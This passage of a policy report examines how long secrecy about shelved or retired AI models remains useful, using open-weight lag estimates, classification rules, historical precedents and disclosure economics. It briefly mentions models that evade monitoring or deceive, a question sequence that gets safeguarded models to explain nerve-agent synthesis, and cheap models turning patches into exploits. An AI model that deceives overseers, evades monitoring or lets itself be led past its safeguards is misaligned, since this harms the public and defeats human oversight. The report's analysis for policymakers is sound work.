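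Aisle also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a security system that can run on many companies' models, and Fort concludes that the system matters more than the model. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* on LessWrong, he argued that Aisle's full system has matched Mythos Preview at finding new flaws. That may be true, but an amateur with a small model doesn't have a specialist firm's system.

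An independent check by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, supports part of Aisle's claim. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was ahead at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose sharply in April and May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, and raised four false alarms.

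Aisle's tests are more informative about what happens after disclosure. The firm gave its models roughly what a published report of a flaw would give an attacker, and cheap models could often understand it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a more worrying result from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a public model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The repairs were public but hadn't yet reached users. Details of an attack should therefore stay secret until most users have installed the repair, which can be long after it was written.

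News that a model is good at hacking goes out of date much sooner. Sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI places two to three months ahead of the trend. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to trusted partners.

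Some of the missing information would never have been much use to attackers. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* criticizes Anthropic for not saying how often Mythos Preview's unfiltered reports were false alarms. The public needed that figure to judge whether the model was as dangerous as the company believed, and a criminal could hardly have used the figure in an attack.

### An estimate from public models

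Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose weights are public, and run it without being monitored. An attacker without a laboratory can therefore use a dangerous capability once an open-weight model has it. The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones roughly indicates how long it is worth hiding what a model can do.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when the open-weight model had to score higher than the earlier leading model.

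Suppose a developer shelves a model that is as capable as the best ones on sale. If open-weight models lag the best ones by four months, secrecy about the shelved model's capabilities is useful for about four months. If the developer had instead released the model and retired it after 18 months, comparable open-weight models would have existed for 14 months by then.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. It found that two recent open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months.

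| Estimate | Lag | How long secrecy helps after shelving | How long comparable open-weight models have existed at retirement, after 18 months of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | 4 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| Epoch AI, general, stricter test | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| AISI, hacking | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 11–14 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 11–12 months |
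| Epoch AI's general estimate, doubled | 8 months | 8 months | 10 months |

The choice of estimate matters a lot for a shelved model but very little for a retired one. Even with an eight-month lag, attackers could have been using something comparable to the retired model for most of a year.

These figures are averages, and they fit unusual models badly. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an open-weight model six months behind the trend would need about 13 months to match it. Epoch AI's margin of error on the seven months runs from three to 13, so this estimate is very rough. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best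 open-weight model for hacking at its release.

A shelved model may also take longer to match than a released one, because outside developers can't train new models on its answers. All these lags come from a period when leading companies kept most of their training methods secret, so they don't show how quickly others would catch up if a company published its methods. A method may therefore be worth keeping secret long after the capability it produced has become common.

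Secrecy about an old model's flaw stays useful after the model is retired if its successor shares the flaw. Suppose a tester finds a sequence of questions that gets a retired model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Its developer trained the replacement on much of the same data, and the questions work on that model too. Publishing them would be as harmful as publishing a flaw in a new product. The developer needs to try the questions on every model still in use and fix any that answer them before it publishes the details.

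### Classified information

Governments can keep secrets for much longer than four months. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets the general rules for classifying information. President Obama signed it in December 2009, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden replaced it. A president can change it without Congress because it isn't a statute.

The order lets authorised officials classify information only if they expect disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Several could cover an AI system, including weapons, intelligence methods, technology related to national security, and weaknesses in infrastructure. Officials aren't supposed to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to.

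The order applies to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. If a company trains a model on intelligence reports under a Pentagon contract, officials can classify the weights and the reason the project failed. If the company trains a model with its own money for ordinary customers, officials generally can't classify that information, and neither can the company. Part of a commercial model's record can still be classified. For example, government scientists might test the model for knowledge of nuclear weapons and classify the questions and results, and the company then couldn't publish them.

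Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If a border agency drops a tool because it kept flagging the wrong travellers, the agency can't classify the error rate just to avoid criticism, but it might be able to if smugglers could use the figures to avoid being flagged. The same document could both embarrass the agency and help smugglers, and officials are unlikely to record that they classified it to avoid embarrassment, so the ban is hard to enforce unless an independent reviewer can read the document.

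The order also limits how long information can stay classified. The official who classifies it must set a date or event for declassification. If neither is obvious, the term is normally ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year they turn 25, unless an exemption applies, so a record from 2026 would be declassified on 31 December 2051. Archivists may still take years to make the record available.

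Twenty-five years is 75 times as long as Epoch AI's four-month lag. It's hard to think of a test score that would need protection for that long. The limit makes more sense for training data, because a model trained on informants' reports might reveal who the informants were, and they or their families could still be in danger decades later. The order has exemptions for cases like this. Automatic declassification doesn't apply to nuclear weapon designs, which are governed by a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act.

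For most AI systems, it would be better to end secrecy after a specific event than on a set date. For example, an official could classify a model's hacking scores until a public model matched them. The order already allows this, and a private developer could put the same condition in its own policy.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a long account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the report partly so that his scientists would know what they could talk about, since anything outside it stayed secret.

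Groves's advisers wrote rules for what Smyth could include. A fact could qualify if competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it once they knew the bomb worked. It could also qualify if about 15 scientists working together in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. The published report explained the physics of fission and outlined how the project had produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. It left out implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb.

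The one-year rule works well for AI because it is based on how long rediscovery would take, not on how impressive or alarming the fact is. Most facts about what a shelved model could do would pass it, since even the eight-month lag is under a year, but an unusual training method might not.

The Smyth Report also shows why editors need to make cuts before publication. The first printing mentioned that a by-product of fission could interfere with a reactor. A later edition omitted this, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but its spies had supplied much more detailed information than the report contained, so it's difficult to tell how much time the report saved the Soviet Union.

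### The H5N1 papers

Biology is a harder case because nobody can patch the human body the way programmers patch software. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections.

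In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings of the two teams' papers without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. At the end of March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board changed its mind. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

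Between December and March, the board learned more about the virus, though the virus itself had not become any safer. Fouchier's version was less deadly to ferrets than some members had thought, and the details might help scientists who watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them. Redacting the details would therefore have kept them from people who could use them to protect others.

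Six members still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and they may have been right. The board couldn't have undone a mistaken publication, and a delay of a few months gave it time to check its first impression.

An AI developer could face the same decision if a shelved model had designed a more dangerous virus. Once other models caught up, more people could get a similar design, but publishing a finished one would still save an attacker the work. The developer could keep the design secret indefinitely and disclose that the model had this ability once the relevant authorities had had time to prepare.

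### Which facts expire

The right period of secrecy depends on the kind of fact, and for most kinds an event ends it.

| Fact about the discontinued system | When secrecy stops being useful |
|---|---|
| What it could do, including its test scores | When outsiders can use a comparable model, typically after four to eight months |
| How the developer trained it | When other developers discover or publish the method |
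| An attack it devised on particular software | When most users have installed the repair |
| A way around its safeguards | When it no longer works on any model in use |
| A design for a biological weapon | Possibly never |
| Users' conversations or informants' names | Not while disclosure could still harm them or their families |

The public may not be able to tell when some of these events have happened. For instance, only the developer may know whether an old trick still works on its new model, so it could claim for years that it does. This is another reason to set a review date for each decision. For the capabilities of a shelved model, six months would be reasonable on current estimates.

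Secrecy about what a model could do has usually lost its value by the time the developer retires the model after 18 months of service. A developer that still won't publish the test results should be able to show that publishing them would reveal something else, such as a weakness in the model that replaced it.

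## Whether a duty to disclose makes developers safer

A law requiring developers to disclose information about their discontinued systems would also change how they build, test and release new ones. Supporters expect it to make developers safer, because they could learn from each other's published failures and would have more reason to prevent faults that outsiders will read about. Others predict that developers would be penalized for withdrawing faulty models, and that staff who expect publication would run fewer tests and write less down. The effect depends partly on how legislators word the duty.

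### The cost of stopping

Suppose a developer has a finished model that would earn it $100 million. Its tests suggest a 12% chance that the model would cause a serious accident, which would cost the company $1 billion. The expected loss from an accident is $120 million, so releasing the model has an expected value of −$20 million. Shelving it has a value of zero, so the developer shelves it.

Now suppose a new law requires developers to disclose the faults of shelved models only, and the bad publicity reduces the value of shelving this model by 30, to −30. Releasing it is still worth −20, so the developer releases the dangerous model that legislators wanted to tell the public about.

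If the law covers the faults of released models too, release costs another 30 and is worth −50. Shelving is the better choice again.

| Duty to disclose | Value of release | Value of shelving | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 0 | Shelve |
| Shelved models only | −20 | −30 | Release |
| Shelved and released models | −50 | −30 | Shelve |

The one-sided rule changes only borderline decisions. With no duty to disclose, this developer releases a model if the chance of an accident is below 10%. The rule raises that threshold to 13%, so the developer also releases models with a risk between those figures.

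A rule that covers both released and shelved models can still fail if disclosure harms the company much less in one case than in the other. Suppose the company can put a released model's fault on page 140 of a mostly favorable system card, and so loses only 5 by disclosing it. Release is then worth −25, which is again better than shelving. The law therefore has to require companies to disclose the same faults equally prominently in both cases.

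American state laws currently take the opposite approach, requiring a public report when a company deploys a frontier model but not when it shelves one. Legislators could add a short notice for shelved models without pushing this developer towards release, if the notice were no more burdensome than the existing report. A confidential report would also be fairly safe. If telling only a regulator lowers the company's payoff by 10, shelving is worth −10, which is still better than −20 for release, even under a one-sided rule.

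The example assumes that the company pays for the whole accident. If half the loss falls on other people, the company's expected loss is only 60 and release is worth 40, so it releases the model under all three rules. Disclosure would prevent the release only if publicity about the fault hurt sales of a released model far more than it hurt a company that had shelved one. If customers who read about the fault bought 80 less, for example, release would be worth −40, and the company would shelve the model because shelving is worth −30. Customers might well react that strongly to a fault that endangers them, but they have less reason to if it endangers only strangers.

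### Tests and written records

A developer can also avoid disclosing a fault by never looking for it. Suppose that before testing, the company thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or to have the fault in the example, and that a sound model is worth 100. Releasing the model untested is then worth 40, the average of 100 and −20. Testing the model and shelving it if it has the fault is worth 50, the average of 100 and 0, so the company does better by testing.

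If the duty covers both shelved and released models, a company that tests its model and finds the fault shelves it and loses 30. Testing is then worth the average of 100 and −30, or 35. Releasing the model untested is still worth 40, because the company has no known fault to disclose. The duty corrects the decision to release, but it also gives the company a reason to skip the test.

Requiring developers to report any standard tests they skip would help too. Legislators could also reduce what a company loses by disclosing a fault. The company keeps testing as long as that loss is less than 20, which is another reason to keep public notices short and send the details to a regulator in confidence. The state laws already help a little, because they don't treat deception in a test designed to provoke it as a reportable incident.

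A duty to disclose may also discourage staff from putting problems in writing. An engineer who thinks a journalist may read her report can telephone her manager instead. The company then has no written record of what she found, and the next team may train a model with the same fault. Exempting internal discussions from the duty would reduce this risk.

### What silence tells outsiders

A duty to disclose might be unnecessary if silence already made a company look bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this idea in separate papers in 1981. Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10, and each can prove its product's quality at no cost. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality, 5.5. Sellers with a quality of 6 or more will therefore prove it to get a higher price.

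Buyers then know that the silent sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, so they pay only the average, 3. The sellers with 4 and 5 then disclose, which lowers the average among the rest to 2. The seller with 3 discloses next, then the seller with 2. Only the seller of the worst product gains nothing by disclosing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Unravelling depends on buyers treating silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, so unravelling stopped early. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what senders had withheld. Senders mostly predicted the receivers' behaviour correctly, and those who expected receivers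 to be trusting withheld more.

An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes from this research that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. That would be difficult with shelved AI models because people who hear nothing about a model normally never find out that there was anything to disclose. By contrast, a diner who falls ill at a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene rating learns something about such restaurants.

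Even an outsider who treats all silence as suspicious can't judge a silent developer accurately if she doesn't know whether it has shelved a model. Suppose ten developers are silent, two because they have shelved a deceptive model and eight because they have shelved nothing. She can't tell them apart, so she can conclude at most that each has a 20% chance of hiding such a model. The two that are hiding one face much less suspicion than they deserve, and the other eight can't easily prove that they have nothing to disclose.

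A narrow duty, requiring every developer to report only that it had shelved a model, could restart the process. Outsiders would know which two companies to ask for a reason, and a refusal to answer would look bad. A company that had dropped its model to save money would want to say so and, ideally, let an auditor confirm it. Some companies would still get away with staying silent about their reasons, as the senders in the experiment did.

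### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Hospitals have a similar reason to keep quiet about mistakes, since a patient who learns of one may sue. Until 2001 the University of Michigan Health System typically gave claims for compensation to a defence lawyer. That July it began investigating claims itself. If it found a medical error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. Otherwise it explained why it had found no error and fought the claim if necessary. By February 2003 it had made the programme part of its wider work on patient safety.

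Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, studied 1,131 claims made between July 1995 and September 2007. The number of claims and their costs fell after the program began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
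| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

These figures can't establish that openness caused the fall, because the study had no comparison group of hospitals. Michigan had restricted malpractice claims by law in 1994, and claims across the state were declining in the later years of the study. The health system's actuaries had expected its claims rate to stay level, and the actual rate was over 25% lower. That is some evidence of an effect, but much weaker evidence than a comparison group could have provided.

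*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a programme like Michigan's, admitting errors and offering compensation, with trends at hospitals that didn't. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures didn't change significantly, and none of the four did worse. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that only 5% of the events in the programme led to a claim or lawsuit. Admitting errors and offering compensation therefore probably doesn't raise a hospital's costs, though Michigan's large savings may be unusual.

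The Michigan figures also show that openness with patients didn't stop staff from reporting errors in writing. The number of incidents reported to the health system's risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though staff knew that the hospital might tell a patient about an error they reported. Part of the increase may have had other causes, since reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000.

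Michigan protected its staff while being open with patients. It usually settled claims in the institution's name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. A nurse who reported an error could expect the hospital to take most of the blame. A hospital that published the names of staff who made mistakes might have had a very different result.

None of this shows that patients became safer. More incident reports could mean more errors, better reporting or both, and a fall in lawsuits measures what patients did after an injury. Experts quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Study* wanted more research on whether these programmes improve safety. Kachalia and colleagues note that Michigan compensated 43% of claims after the change, compared with about 50% before, which might raise doubts about whether it disclosed every error. They also suggest harmless explanations,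 such as fewer injuries.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

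The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others use it to report hazards and mistakes, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes people who break its rules, helps pay for the system. NASA runs the system because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the people in a report. They warn the authorities about urgent hazards and put many of the anonymous reports in a public database. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that the regulator won't ask for the identities or use the reports to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with names attached.

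Pilots also get limited immunity if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years, and must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

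Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month at the start to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026, the system had received over 2.3 million reports, and NASA had sent out more than 8,150 alerts. The briefing calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", so the evidence for ASRS, like Michigan's, is stronger on reporting than on safety.

It is less clear how much the immunity contributes. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses, from 1968 to 1971. When the agency revoked the immunity after about a year, reports fell so sharply that it eventually gave up the scheme. In 1976, NASA took over from a later, short-lived FAA programme, and reports rose about tenfold.

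Both claims come from testimony to Congress in 1979 by people who wanted to keep the immunity. The tenfold rise is also weak evidence that immunity increased reporting, since the FAA's programme seems to have waived penalties too. Pilots may have reported more to NASA because they distrusted the FAA.

The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, argued in 1979 that the immunity let offenders escape. His agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and he said the immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they thought they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check for a report within the 45 days allowed.

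Before the two sides compromised, one report protected everybody involved in an incident. Under the compromise, it protected only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no earlier violation. Later figures show that reporting grew, though more flying and online forms probably account for part of the growth. Reporters seem to need some protection from punishment, but not as much as ASRS first gave them.

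### How far this applies to AI developers

The near miss before Flight 514 is the closest parallel to a shelved AI model. An airline learned of a danger and warned its own staff, but had no routine way to warn anyone else. Similarly, if one developer discovers that a training method produces a model that hides its actions, its rivals may be using the same method at the time. They need the warning much more than the name of the company that gave it.

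Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of pilots could have written a given report. A notice that "a developer recently dropped a large model because it evaded monitoring" would let people in the industry guess which company it was, especially if one had just postponed a launch. Individual engineers who file reports would also be easy to identify, because a small team may be the only people who know about a fault. Protecting them from dismissal would be more reliable than promising secrecy.

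The limits on pilots' immunity are easier to copy. A regulator could promise not to fine developers for faults they find in their own tests and report within ten days. The promise wouldn't cover deliberately concealed faults or damage to outsiders, such as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. This would give developers less reason to avoid testing. However, a regulator can waive only its own penalties, and developers may be more afraid of losing customers.

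Michigan's experience is more relevant to withdrawn systems than to shelved ones, because patients, like rejected job applicants, may have a claim for compensation. But an injured patient often suspects that something went wrong, so an early admission can prevent a lawsuit that was already likely. An applicant who has never heard of the hiring tool won't sue over it, so disclosure exposes the employer to claims it wouldn't otherwise face, possibly from 20,000 applicants at once. Employers are therefore unlikely to save money as Michigan did, and few will disclose voluntarily.

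Disclosure also helps competitors more in AI than in medicine. A hospital that explains a surgical error gives other hospitals very little advantage, but an AI developer that explains a failed training run shows its competitors what doesn't work. It gets nothing back unless they have to share their failures too. This favours a duty on every large developer over a voluntary scheme, even though the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary.

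The legal duties on AI developers are too new for a study as long as Michigan's. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and its anonymised annual incident reports may not show how any one company responded.

Developers' early behaviour suggests that they regard these duties as a burden. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against California's law before it passed. The missing European summaries of training data and OpenAI's slow report of the Medicare breach also suggest this. These cases support the assumption that disclosure burdens companies, but they don't show whether developers have begun to test less or release models they would otherwise have shelved.

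Penalties may also be too small to change much. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the large developers that most of the duties apply to. If admitting a fault would cost such a company $30 million in lost business, as in the earlier example, the fine alone wouldn't persuade it to comply, even if it were certain to be caught. It would also have to fear the publicity if someone exposed the concealment.

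Regulators could start to measure the effects by recording how many tests each developer runs on a new model, how many models it shelves after testing, and how both figures change when a duty takes effect. Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, would be a convenient way to collect these figures. With so few companies, the results would be rough, and an auditor would need to ask why the numbers had changed. If a developer shelved fewer models, for example, it might have become more reckless, or it might have learned to find faults earlier in training.
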